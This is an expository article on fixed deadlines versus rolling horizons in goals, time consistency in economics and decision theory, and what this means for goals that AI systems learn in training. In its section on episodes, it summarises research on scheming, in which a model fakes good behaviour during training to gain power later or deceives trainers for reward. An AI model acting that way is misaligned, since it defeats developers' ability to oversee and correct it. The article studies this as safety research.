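# Fixed deadlines and rolling horizons: time limits on goals and their consistency over time

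## Two ways to put a time limit on a goal

A time limit on a goal is a point after which outcomes no longer count towards it. There are two kinds. A shopkeeper who wants to sell as much as possible by 31 December has a *fixed deadline*, a date that doesn't change. A shopkeeper who wants, every day, to maximise sales over the next 30 days has a *rolling horizon*. Its end moves forward by a day each morning, so the shopkeeper never reaches it.

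Suppose both shopkeepers start work on 2 December, when 30 selling days remain in the year, counting that day and the 31st. That morning their goals cover the same days, so they would rank every possible plan in the same order. On 3 December the shopkeeper with the deadline has 29 days left, while the other has 30 again, the last of them 1 January. Suppose also that a customer will buy either one coat on 31 December or three coats on 1 January. On 2 December both shopkeepers would choose the single coat, because 1 January falls outside the period each goal covers. On 3 December the shopkeeper with the deadline still prefers the single coat, but the other now prefers the three, even though the offer is the same and neither shopkeeper has learned anything new.

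Economists have studied reversals of this kind since the 1950s, and the same problem later turned up in the theory of artificial agents.

### Weights on future steps

The difference is easier to handle in symbols. Count time in steps, which may be days, moves in a game or actions by a computer program, and describe a goal by how much the outcome at each step counts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let that weight depend both on the step at which the outcome occurs and on the step from which the agent looks ahead. Write d(k,t) for the weight on step t when the present step is k, and r(t) for the outcome at step t (sales, say, or the reward that an AI system receives). Seen from step k, the value of a plan is then

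V(k) = d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

and the agent prefers the plan with the highest value, or the highest expected value if the outcomes are uncertain. Weights on past steps drop out, since nothing the agent does at step k can alter them. Doubling every weight makes no difference either, because it doubles the value of every plan. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a choice.

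In this notation the two limits are short to write:

- **Fixed deadline T:** d(k,t) = 1 if t ≤ T, and 0 if t > T.
- **Rolling horizon N:** d(k,t) = 1 if k ≤ t ≤ k+N−1, and 0 if t > k+N−1.

The present step k appears twice in the condition for the rolling horizon but not at all in the condition for the fixed deadline. With T = 10 and N = 10, the weights at steps 1, 2 and 5 are as follows, and every later step not listed has weight 0.

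| Present step k | Fixed deadline: steps with weight 1 | Rolling horizon: steps with weight 1 | Weight on step 11, fixed deadline | Weight on step 11, rolling horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 (ten steps) | 1 to 10 (ten steps) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 (nine steps) | 2 to 11 (ten steps) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 (six steps) | 5 to 14 (ten steps) | 0 | 1 |

Under the fixed deadline, the weight on any given future step never changes, but the number of steps that count shrinks, with T−k+1 left at step k. From step 11 on, none are left, and the agent is indifferent between all plans. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which gives its agents this kind of lifetime, remarks that an agent in that position has presumably retired. Under the rolling horizon, the number of steps that count is always ten, but the weights on particular steps change. For example,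 step 11 is worth nothing at step 1 and as much as any other step from step 2 onwards.

Many real time limits are first stated as durations. "Maximise sales over the next 100 days" names no date, so it can become either a fixed deadline or a rolling horizon, depending on when the agent works out where the 100 days end. If the agent does this once, on starting the task, the result is a *start-anchored deadline*. For a task that begins at step s and lasts L steps, the last step that counts is s+L−1, so a 100-step task that begins at step 1 has T = 100. At step 40 the agent has 61 steps left, counting the present one, and at step 100 it has one. A start-anchored deadline is therefore a fixed deadline from the moment somebody sets it. If the agent instead works out the end afresh at every step, always counting from the present, it has a rolling horizon. A shop sign that reads "back in ten minutes"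 works the same way, since the ten minutes start again for each person who reads it.

### What other writers call them

The literature has no settled names for these limits, and some of the names in use are misleading. Lattimore and Hutter call a rolling horizon a "constant horizon" and a fixed deadline a "fixed lifetime". Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls a rolling horizon a "moving horizon". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses "fixed horizon" for a lifetime that ends at a known step m, so the number of steps remaining counts down. "Constant horizon" and "fixed horizon" therefore sound like synonyms, but the first means that the length stays the same and the second that the end does.

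A textbook definition can fit both kinds of time limit. *Agent Design Space*, part of an online AI textbook, defines a "finite horizon planner" as an agent that looks ahead a fixed finite number of stages, and gives the example of a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment. The doctor has a start-anchored deadline, since only the treatment remains after the test. But an agent that looked two stages ahead at every stage would also satisfy the definition, and it would have a rolling horizon.

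The sources also differ slightly on whether to count the last step. Lattimore and Hutter's formula for a fixed lifetime counts only the steps before m, whereas *Sequential Extensions* counts outcomes up to and including m. The definition of a fixed deadline above includes T. The difference doesn't matter as long as the end stays fixed.

"Horizon" also has two uses that differ from a time limit on a goal. The first is how far ahead a program searches. Hutter points out that chess programs often look a set number of moves ahead, because a full search would take far too long, and add a rough estimate of how good the final position is. The rolling limit applies only to the search, not to the aim of winning the game. A search limit can still cause the same trouble as a limited goal, and Hutter warns that it can lead to agents that change their minds. The second use is a measure of ability. *The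 Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, describes an AI system's "time horizon" as the length of task that the system completes at a set rate of reliability, such as 50%, where length is the time a person would need. A system could have a time horizon of many hours in this sense and give no weight to anything that happens after its next action.

### Calendar dates and distances from the present

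The economist Robert Strotz drew the underlying distinction more than half a century before most of this work. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he imagined a person choosing the best way to consume a fixed stock of goods over some period. He asked whether the person would stick to the plan if free to reconsider it later, even when everything turned out as expected.

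His answer depends on why a future pleasure gets the weight it does. Strotz took as his example the champagne he might drink next 26 September. He might give that pleasure a certain weight because the date lies so many weeks away, or because 26 September is his birthday. If distance is the reason, the weight will change as the day comes nearer, and probably rise. If the birthday is the reason, the weight will stay the same as the date approaches. In his formula the value of consuming an amount C at date t, seen from the present date τ, is a product

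λ(t−τ) · u(C,t)

where u is the satisfaction that the consumption brings at that date and λ is a weight that depends only on how far off the date is. A birthday enters through the t in u. Remoteness enters through λ. As the present moves forward, λ slides along with it, while u stays attached to the calendar.

Strotz had in mind weights that fade with distance, but the distinction also applies to sharp cut-offs. A fixed deadline weights outcomes only by their date, while a rolling horizon weights them only by how far in the future they are. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains an AI counterpart of the birthday, in which the reward at a given step keeps the same weight whatever step the agent has reached. This setup allows a finite horizon that ends at a set step, among other cases.

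Strotz also explained that economists had commonly overlooked the distinction because it has no consequences in a theory that treats the present date as fixed. Someone who studied the shopkeepers' plans only on 2 December, for example, could not have told which shopkeeper had which goal. To find out, an observer would have to wait, or ask each shopkeeper how they expect to judge the same plans on a later day.

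An agent is *dynamically consistent*, or time consistent, if a plan it judges best now is one it will still judge best later, provided it learns nothing unexpected in between. A shopkeeper who drops a plan because the supplier has gone bankrupt is responding to news, which doesn't make the shopkeeper inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter's definition allows for news by comparing plans history by history. For every course that events might take up to some step, the best action must be the same under the weights from any earlier step as under the weights from that step. Every fixed deadline meets this condition, but a rolling horizon of two or more steps does not.

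An agent can be inconsistent over time without making a mistake at any particular moment. On 3 December, the shopkeeper with the rolling horizon is right to want the three coats, given that day's goal. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" about a person who is in conflict with their later self, so long as the person allows for that conflict in advance.

### Episodes, and goals that outlast them

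The question matters in practice for AI because developers train AI systems over limited stretches of time and want to know whether the resulting goals have time limits too. Most current methods train a model through small changes to its internal parameters that would have improved its score. These changes are based on *gradients*, which indicate how each parameter affects the score. One stretch of such training is usually called an *episode*. *The Horizon Gap* gives the term's ordinary meaning, which is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out.

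Carlsmith (2023) needed a stricter notion for *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. Consequences of the model's actions that come too late to influence the gradients lie outside the episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, for example, the episode cannot be longer than six months, since nothing that happens after 1 July can affect any adjustment to the model. It may well be much shorter. The 1 July cutoff is a fixed deadline, so for an action on 1 June, only a month of consequences could affect training.

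The two senses can differ, and Carlsmith warns against assuming that what developers call an episode is the span that training covers. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, but training also encourages it to do internal work that helps with later tokens. The span that training covers is therefore longer than a single prediction, even if developers call each prediction an episode. Carlsmith gives a clearer example from experiments that David Krueger and colleagues published in 2020. Each day, which the experimenters might call an episode, a simple agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If training didn't push the agent to consider later days, it should learn to take the point, and with one common training method it did. With another, called Q-learning, the outcome depended on the settings. Of five agents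 whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take the point and two learned to give the 10 points away almost 90% of the time. Those two acted as though later days' rewards mattered, even though the method was designed to ignore them. From here on, "episode" has Carlsmith's meaning.

A *beyond-episode goal* gives weight to consequences after the episode ends. Training cannot directly reward a model for such consequences, but it can still produce a model that values them. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The goal "maximise gold coins over all time" might earn just as much reward during those ten minutes, in which case the gradients would not favour the ten-minute goal. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that goals come without time limits by default.

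The concern is *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training, and so appears to share its developers' aims, in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. The benefits of that power come after the episode ends, so a model that gives no weight to anything after the episode has no reason to scheme. It may still deceive its trainers to get reward within the episode.

A goal with a short time limit can still extend past the end of the episode if the limit is a rolling horizon rather than a fixed deadline, so "the model only cares about the next N steps" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. In an episode of 100 steps, a goal with a fixed deadline at step 100 never gives weight to anything later. A goal with a rolling horizon of 10 steps stays inside the episode until step 91, when its window covers steps 91 to 100. At step 92 the window reaches step 101, and by step 100 it extends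 nine steps past the end. If the window is as long as the episode, it crosses the end at step 2. This is still far from scheming, since a model that cares about only nine steps beyond the episode may find nothing worth scheming for, and Carlsmith's account has other requirements, including that the model understands it is in training.

### An exchange between Krueger and Shah

Confusing the two limits has led AI safety researchers to talk past each other. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, discussed the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. In the comments, Krueger suggested an example of a system that might pursue its goals extremely competently without being fully rational: an AI with a finite horizon of a million years and no other restrictions. Krueger wrote that there might be a sense in which it was irrational, since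 its preferences could be inconsistent over time. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, did not see the problem. If the system was superintelligent, it sounded both rational and competently goal-directed to him.

Krueger then asked about a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, or zero. Shah replied that an AI with a horizon of zero would never do anything and so was "basically a rock". He later attributed this remark to a misunderstanding about where the counting starts. The AI with a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second still seemed rational to him, though he found its preferences weird. He added that people have many limited preferences that nobody calls irrational. Someone may want to win at least one Olympic medal and care less about further ones, or to be the youngest person ever to achieve something, or to eat ice cream in the next half hour and not care much after that.

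None of these examples need involve a rolling horizon. The medal has no time limit. The current holder's age sets a fixed deadline for breaking a record for being the youngest. In the ice cream example, "in the next half hour" could mean either a fixed deadline or a rolling horizon. Said at three o'clock, it most naturally means "by half past three", which is a start-anchored deadline. It would be a rolling horizon only if the speaker at ten past three wanted ice cream by twenty to four, and kept moving the deadline later while the craving lasted.

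Shah suggested treating a preference about time as a preference about the state of the world, by including the current time in the state. Krueger objected that an agent has only an impression of what time it is, and Shah answered that an agent likewise has only an impression of whether Alice has won a medal. Krueger's point has some force against fixed deadlines, since an agent that loses track of the date cannot tell whether its deadline has passed. But it does not explain the inconsistency of a rolling horizon, because a shopkeeper with a perfect calendar would still switch to the three coats on 3 December.

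A remark about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, cleared things up. Krueger's impression, from AIXI researchers and their papers, was that versions with a finite horizon had inconsistent preferences even though they took their entire history into account and so could, in effect, tell the time. Shah now saw that Krueger meant a system that acts as if its goals will last 5 seconds and, 2 seconds later, acts as if they will last 5 seconds more. Shah had been thinking of agents that care about the next 5 seconds at the start, the next 3 seconds after 2 have passed, and nothing at the end. He agreed that the agents Krueger described were inconsistent over time, and said they seemed to him both less rational and less competently goal-directed.

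Shah gave no argument for that last judgement, so the exchange is better evidence that the two limits are easily confused than that a rolling horizon is or isn't a defect. Krueger's impression of the AIXI literature was also only half right. Hutter does find that an agent with a moving horizon can change its mind, but *Sequential Extensions* shows that a sliding horizon of fixed size is inconsistent over time while a fixed finite lifetime is not. Krueger's phrase "finite-horizon variants" covered both cases.

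## Why a rolling horizon is inconsistent over time and a fixed deadline is not

In the coat example, an agent with a rolling horizon of N = 10 knows that at step 2 it will have to choose between one coat (1 unit of reward) at step 10 and three coats (3 units) at step 11. At step 1 its window ends at step 10, so it plans to take the one coat. At step 2 the window extends to step 11, so it takes the three coats instead.

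A fixed deadline causes no such switch, wherever it falls. The agent plans to take the single unit if T = 10 and the three units if T = 11, and in both cases it follows its plan.

The rolling agent's preference between two rewards changes only as the edge of its window moves past them. Suppose the agent can choose either 1 unit at step 12 or 3 units at step 13. At steps 1 and 2, neither reward counts, so the agent is indifferent. At step 3, the window reaches step 12 and the agent prefers the single unit. At step 4, the window reaches step 13, and from then on the agent prefers the three units. If the rewards were five steps apart, the agent would prefer the earlier one for five steps, however small it was, before switching to the larger.

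This is the opposite of the change of mind that economists and psychologists usually study. Many people, as Lattimore and Hutter note, would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. This is usually called present bias, and it leads people to spend what they had meant to save. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) quotes the standard definition, in which the earlier of two future moments gets more relative weight as it comes closer. Under a rolling horizon, the earlier moment gets less relative weight. At step 1, step 10 has full weight and step 11 has none, and at step 2 they are equal. The agent therefore becomes more patient at the edge of its window and holds out for a reward it had planned to forgo.

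Strotz wrote in a footnote that someone whose weights rose with distance in time would be a kind of miser, who saves for a planned expense and keeps postponing it. The weights in a rolling horizon never rise with distance, but they can lead to the same postponement, in the worst case forever.

### The test for consistency

The example shows only that one rolling horizon is inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter found a condition that settles the matter for any set of weights. They first proved it in 2011, and Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, gave a tidier version. An agent is dynamically consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

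d(k,t) = α(k) · d(1,t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, the agent's weights at step k must equal its original weights on the remaining steps t, all multiplied by the same positive number. That number may differ from one step k to another.

One half of the proof covers the case where the weights at step k are the original ones multiplied by a positive number α(k). The value of every plan for the remaining steps is then also multiplied by α(k). This leaves the order of the values unchanged, so the best plan is still the best.

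The other half shows that this condition is necessary. Lattimore and Hutter use an environment where the agent makes a single choice, at step k, between a reward of size r at step t₁ and a reward of size 1 at a later step t₂. A consistent agent must have the same set of best plans at step k as at step 1, whatever r, t₁ and t₂ are.

The proof starts with weights of zero. Suppose some future step has a positive weight at step 1 but a weight of zero at step k. Let t₂ be that step and set r = 0, so that the choice is between 1 unit at t₂ and nothing. At step 1 the agent strictly prefers the unit. At step k both options are worth zero, so both are best. The two sets of best plans differ, which contradicts consistency. The same argument rules out a weight that is zero at step 1 and positive at step k, so a consistent agent must give zero weight to the same future steps at step k as at step 1.

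For steps t₁ and t₂ with positive weight, the exchange rate d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁) is the number of units at t₁ that the agent, at step k, would accept in place of 1 unit at t₂. If no single multiple connects the two sets of weights, the exchange rate for some pair of steps must have changed between step 1 and step k. Suppose it was 0.5 at step 1 and is 0.9 at step k, and let r be 0.7. At step 1 the agent prefers 0.7 units at t₁, because 1 unit at t₂ is worth only 0.5 units at t₁. At step k the unit at t₂ is worth 0.9 units at t₁, so the agent prefers that. Any r between the old rate and the new one gives a reversal, so a consistent agent's exchange rates can never change.

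A fixed deadline satisfies the condition with α(k) = 1 at every step, because the weights never change. After the deadline, every remaining weight is zero, as it was at the start, so any positive α(k) satisfies the condition.

With a rolling horizon of two or more steps, step 2 has weight 1 whether viewed from step 1 or step 2, so α(2) would have to be 1. But step N+1 has weight 0 viewed from step 1 and weight 1 viewed from step 2, and no multiple of 0 is 1. The exchange rate between steps N and N+1 goes from 0 to 1 as the window moves, so any r between 0 and 1 gives a reversal. The opening example is the case r = 1/3, with both rewards multiplied by three.

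An agent can follow an unchanging rule and still be inconsistent over time. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore of how programs learn from reward, describes two ways to use a sum of rewards over the next h steps. In the first, the agent takes the best action for h remaining steps, then the best for h−1, and so on down to 1. This is a start-anchored deadline. The agent may act differently in the same situation depending on how much time is left, but it keeps to its plan. In the second, called receding-horizon control, the agent has a rolling horizon. It always takes the best action for h remaining steps, so its rule for choosing actions never changes, but at every step it may drop the plan it made at the step before.

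### Weights that depend only on distance

Strotz had already settled an important special case in 1955. Suppose that the weight on an outcome depends only on how far off it is, so that d(k,t) = w(t−k) for some list of weights w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. Consistency between steps 1 and 2 then requires a positive α with w(t−2) = α·w(t−1) for every t from 2 onwards. Putting in t = 2, 3 and 4 gives

w(0) = α·w(1), w(1) = α·w(2), w(2) = α·w(3),

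and the pattern continues. Each weight is 1/α times the one before it. With γ written for 1/α, the weight at distance n is γⁿ·w(0), which is geometric discounting. No other weights that depend only on distance are consistent.

Strotz proved this in continuous time and called it the "harmony case". In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Under geometric weights, the relative importance of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person confirms the earlier decision. Under a rolling horizon, by contrast, the ratio of each weight to the one before is 1 up to the edge of the window and 0 just past it.

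Setting γ = 1 gives every future step the same weight. This passes the test for consistency over time, but the total reward may be infinite, and then the agent can't compare plans. Lattimore and Hutter allow it only in environments where the rewards still to come shrink towards zero.

A fixed deadline is compatible with Strotz's result because its weights depend on the date. Strotz's consumer also had a plan that ended at a fixed date T, and Strotz supposed that the person had only "idle curiosity" about events after that. Weights that fade geometrically and then drop to zero at a fixed date are therefore consistent over time. If they drop to zero at the edge of a rolling window instead, they are inconsistent, because the step just past the edge goes from zero weight to some weight as the window moves.

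Economists have often misremembered Strotz's result as the stronger claim that only geometric discounting is consistent. Drouhin traces the mistake to the range of cases people considered, since the claim holds only among weights that depend solely on how far away a date is. For a person who plans consumption up to a fixed end date, Drouhin proves a theorem much like Lattimore and Hutter's. The date of decision may multiply the value of all future consumption by a common factor, but it may not affect how one future date compares with another. For example, someone who always cares more about consumption in summer than in winter is consistent, even though their weights rise and fall with the calendar.

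Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent is consistent over time if it uses any single list of weights for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never revises it. *A Model-Free Universal AI (2026)*, a work on ideal learning agents, defines time-consistent discounting in this way, as one sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum. Hutter discusses one such list, which gives step t the weight 1/(t(t+1)). At step k, half of all the remaining weight lies in the next k steps, so the agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 100 steps ahead at step 100. An effective horizon can therefore move forward, and even lengthen, without making the agent reverse a ranking, as long as the relative weights of particular steps stay the same.

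### Three properties, any two of which imply the third

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separated three properties that earlier work had tended to conflate. *Dynamic consistency* means that a person's preference between outcomes on fixed dates stays the same as time passes. *Time invariance* means that their preference between outcomes at given delays doesn't depend on the day they choose. If they prefer a small payment in two days to a large one in three when asked on Monday, they should still prefer a small payment in two days to a large one in three when asked on Tuesday. *Stationarity* means that a preference held at one time stays the same if both outcomes are postponed equally. If on Monday they prefer the small payment on Wednesday to the large one on Thursday, they should also on Monday prefer the small payment on Thursday to the large one on Friday.

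Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose a person's preferences are time invariant and dynamically consistent, and on Monday the person prefers the small payment on Wednesday to the large one on Thursday. By time invariance, on Tuesday they will prefer the small payment on Thursday to the large one on Friday. By consistency, they must already have that preference on Monday, so their preferences are stationary. The other two cases work the same way.

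This gives a second way to derive the difference between the two time limits. With T = 10 and N = 10, both agents have the same preferences at step 1. They prefer 3 units at step 10 to 1 unit at step 9, because both rewards count. If each reward is delayed by one step, they prefer 1 unit at step 10 to 3 units at step 11. So neither agent is stationary, and by Halevy's result neither can be both consistent and time invariant. The same is true of any agent with a sharp cut-off that leaves at least two steps in view. The fixed-deadline agent is consistent but not time invariant, while the rolling-horizon agent is time invariant but not consistent.

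| Form of goal | Weight on step t at step k | Dynamically consistent | Time invariant | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline T | 1 up to step T, then 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Rolling horizon N, with N ≥ 2 | 1 for steps k to k+N−1, then 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Geometric, 0 < γ < 1 | γ^(t−k) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted and unbounded | 1 for every future step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Halevy also measured the three properties in people. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between a payment, of either $10 or $100, and another a week later that ranged from slightly less to 10% more. On the first day, they made this choice for "today or next week" and for "in four weeks or in five". Four weeks later, they made the "today or next week" choice again. A second version of the experiment used a gap of five weeks. Comparing the two sets of answers from the first day tests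 stationarity. Comparing the later answers with each of those sets tests the other two properties.

More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those were stationary. About half of the inconsistent students were also stationary. Present bias cannot explain their inconsistency, because a present-biased person is not stationary. These students' preferences must have changed with the calendar. Most such experiments survey people on a single day, which would have misclassified both the consistent students who weren't stationary and the inconsistent students who were.

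### Consistency without time invariance

Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that time invariance is separate from keeping the same preferences, though it can look like part of it. If it were, having a fixed deadline would count as changing one's preferences. Other economists had claimed that a group whose members differ in patience must make inconsistent decisions unless one member dictates them. Millner and Heal reply that this follows only if the group's preferences must also be time invariant.

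Millner and Heal give the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences considers only the present and the future, treats the sisters' claims as equal, and moves some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A consistent planner leaves the money where it is. In Millner and Heal's model, this planner gives Ada's future less weight as the years pass. If Ada discounted each year by a factor of 0.9 and Bertha by 0.99, equal weights at the start would become about 28% for Ada and 72% for Bertha after ten years. The consistent planner's preferences keep changing when measured from the present, because the planner always refers back to the date of the inheritance. A start-anchored deadline is likewise measured from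 a starting date.

Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when successive generations decide how much oil to extract from a national deposit. Each generation measures time from its own present, and earlier generations no longer take part in the decision. An agent with a rolling horizon is more like this series of decision-makers than like one planner with a long memory, though this doesn't settle whether the agent is irrational.

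The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler case. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want one today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you don't want any in ten. These preferences aren't stationary, but they are consistent over time, because you still won't want wine when the tenth day comes. They aren't time invariant either, because you want "wine today" now but won't on that day. Your tastes haven't changed, though. You have wanted the same pattern of wine throughout, and it looks like a change only if the description leaves out the neighbouring days.

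The fixed deadline fails time invariance for a similarly harmless reason. On 2 December, the shopkeeper with the 31 December deadline cares about sales 29 days ahead. On 3 December the shopkeeper does not, because 29 days ahead is now past the deadline, but the goal is the same on both days.

Schwarz also objects that Halevy's definitions assume *separability*, meaning that how much someone wants a thing at one time doesn't depend on what they get at other times. The wine drinker's preferences violate this assumption. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two time limits, because adding up weighted outcomes step by step already assumes separability for both. But it means Halevy's three-way relation may not apply to goals about patterns over time.

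### When the end is uncertain

Often nobody knows when a goal will stop mattering. A shopkeeper may care about sales until the lease ends without knowing when the landlord will end it. Let S(t) be the probability, judged at step 1, that step t will still count. At step 1, the expected value of a reward at step t is its size times S(t), so S(t) acts as the weight. If the goal is still running at step k, the agent should use Bayes' rule to revise the probability that step t will count to S(t)/S(k). This multiplies the original weight of every remaining step by the same factor, 1/S(k), so the condition for consistency holds however the risk of ending varies over time. A fixed deadline is the special case in which S(t) is 1 up to step T and 0 after it.

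Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved the corresponding result in continuous time. A person who updates their chances of survival by Bayes' rule is consistent, whatever pattern those chances follow, as long as any impatience apart from that risk is geometric. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 in a year, but prefer $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten, because a promise that has held for ten years is less likely to fail in the eleventh than a new promise is in its first. When given on the same day, these answers look like present bias. But if the promise holds for ten years, the person will still choose to wait for the $110.

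A rolling horizon cannot arise in this way. The agent would have to be certain at step 1 that step 10 was the last step that counted, and at step 2 that step 11 was. The agent expected to reach step 2, so reaching it gives no reason to change its belief about which step is the last that counts.

An agent's consistency over time depends on whether it updates its weights or starts them afresh. Suppose it faces a constant risk of ending but doesn't know how large the risk is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons (2019)* reproduces Peter Sozou's 1998 result that, with one natural spread of beliefs about the risk, the chances of survival fall along a hyperbola. With suitable numbers, the agent's weights at step 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for steps 1 to 4. Reaching step 2 gives the agent some evidence that the risk is low, and its updated weights for steps 2 to 4 are 1, 2/3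 and 1/2. These are double the original weights for the same steps, so the agent is consistent.

An agent that restarted its weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at step 2 would be inconsistent. Suppose it can have either 0.6 units at step 2 or 1 unit at step 3. At step 1 it plans to wait, since 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30 is less than 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33. At step 2 it takes the 0.6, because the full unit is now worth only 0.5. This present-biased reversal is the opposite of the one at the edge of a rolling window, but both happen because the agent restarts the same list of weights at each step.

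Starting afresh is harmless in one case, when the risk of ending is known and is the same at every step. Surviving then teaches the agent nothing, so updating and starting afresh give the same weights. If the chance of ending after each step is 1/N, the chance of continuing is 1 − 1/N, and a reward n steps away has the weight (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. These are geometric weights with

γ = 1 − 1/N.

The thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (2016)* treats geometric discounting as a limited horizon of this kind, and remarks that people often mistake it for an infinite one. The process has a fixed probability 1−γ of stopping at each step, so it lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which here is N. Economists call the same assumption "perpetual youth" because a person with a constant risk of death has the same life expectancy at every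 age. Drouhin calls the assumption obviously unrealistic for people, but a designer could choose it for an artificial agent.

The constant risk is the nearest consistent substitute for a rolling horizon. With N = 10 it gives γ = 0.9, and the end is always ten steps away on average, counting the present one. The weights add up to 10 at every step, as they do for a rolling horizon of ten steps, but only about 65% of that total falls within the next ten steps. The rest is spread over later steps, with weights that shrink but never reach zero. At step 1, a reward at step 101 has a weight of about 1/38,000, so a large enough reward there would outweigh one unit now. An agent with a rolling horizon of ten steps would ignore that reward whatever its size.

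The risk of ending can also depend on what the agent does. To train agents to respect limits on their behaviour, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2026)* multiplies γ by a probability of continuing that depends on the current situation and action. Breaking a limit makes the modelled process more likely to stop, so all later rewards count for less. This stop need not correspond to any physical breakdown.

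### A horizon of one step

An agent with a rolling horizon of one step (N = 1) cares only about the current step. It is inconsistent under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because step 2 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 2, but only the part of the proof about zero weights applies to it. At step 1 the agent is indifferent between all the ways it might act later, and at step 2 it has a definite preference. The set of best plans has shrunk, which is enough to make the agent inconsistent under the definition, but the agent never prefers one option at one step and the opposite at another. Such a strict reversal would require a later step that matters to the agent at both times, and with N = 1 there is none.

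Such an agent can even make a plan and keep to it. The plan "at every step, do what is best for that step" is among the best plans at step 1 and at every later step. The agent would give up nothing at step 1 to bind its later selves, because it doesn't care what they do.

When N = 1, the formula γ = 1 − 1/N gives γ = 0, and geometric weights with γ = 0 cover only the present step, just as a one-step rolling horizon does. A rolling horizon and a constant risk of ending are therefore the same in this case, though they differ for every larger N. The agent behaves as if every step were certain to be its last. It cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs at the next step, because it gave reaching that step a probability of zero and the update would require dividing by zero.

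Strict preference reversals begin at a horizon of N = 2 steps. At step 1, an agent with a two-step horizon prefers 1 unit at step 2 to 3 units at step 3, but at step 2 it prefers the 3 units.

### Nearly consistent weights

A computer stores numbers with small rounding errors, so even an agent built with geometric weights may fail the exact test. Lattimore and Hutter asked how much harm a small inconsistency can do. They measure this harm by *regret*, which is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent does when it follows its current weights at each later step. Both values use the weights from step 1. In the opening example, the agent wanted the single unit at step 1, but what it later takes has no value by its step-1 weights, so the regret is the whole value of the plan.

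Lattimore and Hutter's theorem limits the regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weights on the remaining steps can change from each step to the next. The regret is at most the sum of all these changes, up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter at step 1, plus a small allowance for those rewards. Rounding errors change the weights very little, so they cause very little regret. Lattimore and Hutter also constructed cases in which the regret almost reaches this limit, so a guarantee of this form cannot be much stronger.

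The theorem also covers a program that has geometric weights but can only look N steps ahead, and so gives zero weight to anything later. Strictly speaking, this program has a rolling horizon and is inconsistent, but the step that enters each time its window moves has only a small weight. With γ = 0.9 and a window of 50 steps, the regret is at most about 0.05, out of a possible total value of about 10. With a window of 10 steps, the bound is a little over 2, out of a possible total of about 6.5. A long enough window brings the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

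The theorem gives no such guarantee for a rolling horizon with equal weights. Each time the window moves, a step goes from weight 0 to weight 1, and over N moves these changes add up to about N. N steps of reward can also be worth at most N, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent losing everything it wanted at step 1. A longer window doesn't help, because the total change and the maximum reward grow together.

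## How an agent with a rolling horizon behaves

Lattimore and Hutter give a simple case in which an agent with a rolling horizon loses everything it wanted at step 1. At each step the agent can wait or collect a reward, but it can collect only once. The reward for collecting at step k is k/(k+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The agent has a rolling horizon of N = 2, so it cares only about the current step and the next one. Here, as in all the examples that follow, the agent can neither bind its later selves nor change its goal.

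The agent's behavior then depends on how it expects its later selves to choose. A *naive agent* plans as if its later selves will carry out its present plan. A *sophisticated agent* predicts what its later selves will choose and takes those choices into account when it plans.

### Waiting forever

At step 1 the naive agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, planning to collect at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. The gain from waiting shrinks to about one ten-thousandth by step 100 but never reaches zero. The agent therefore waits at every step and gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter call this an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent weights can cause.

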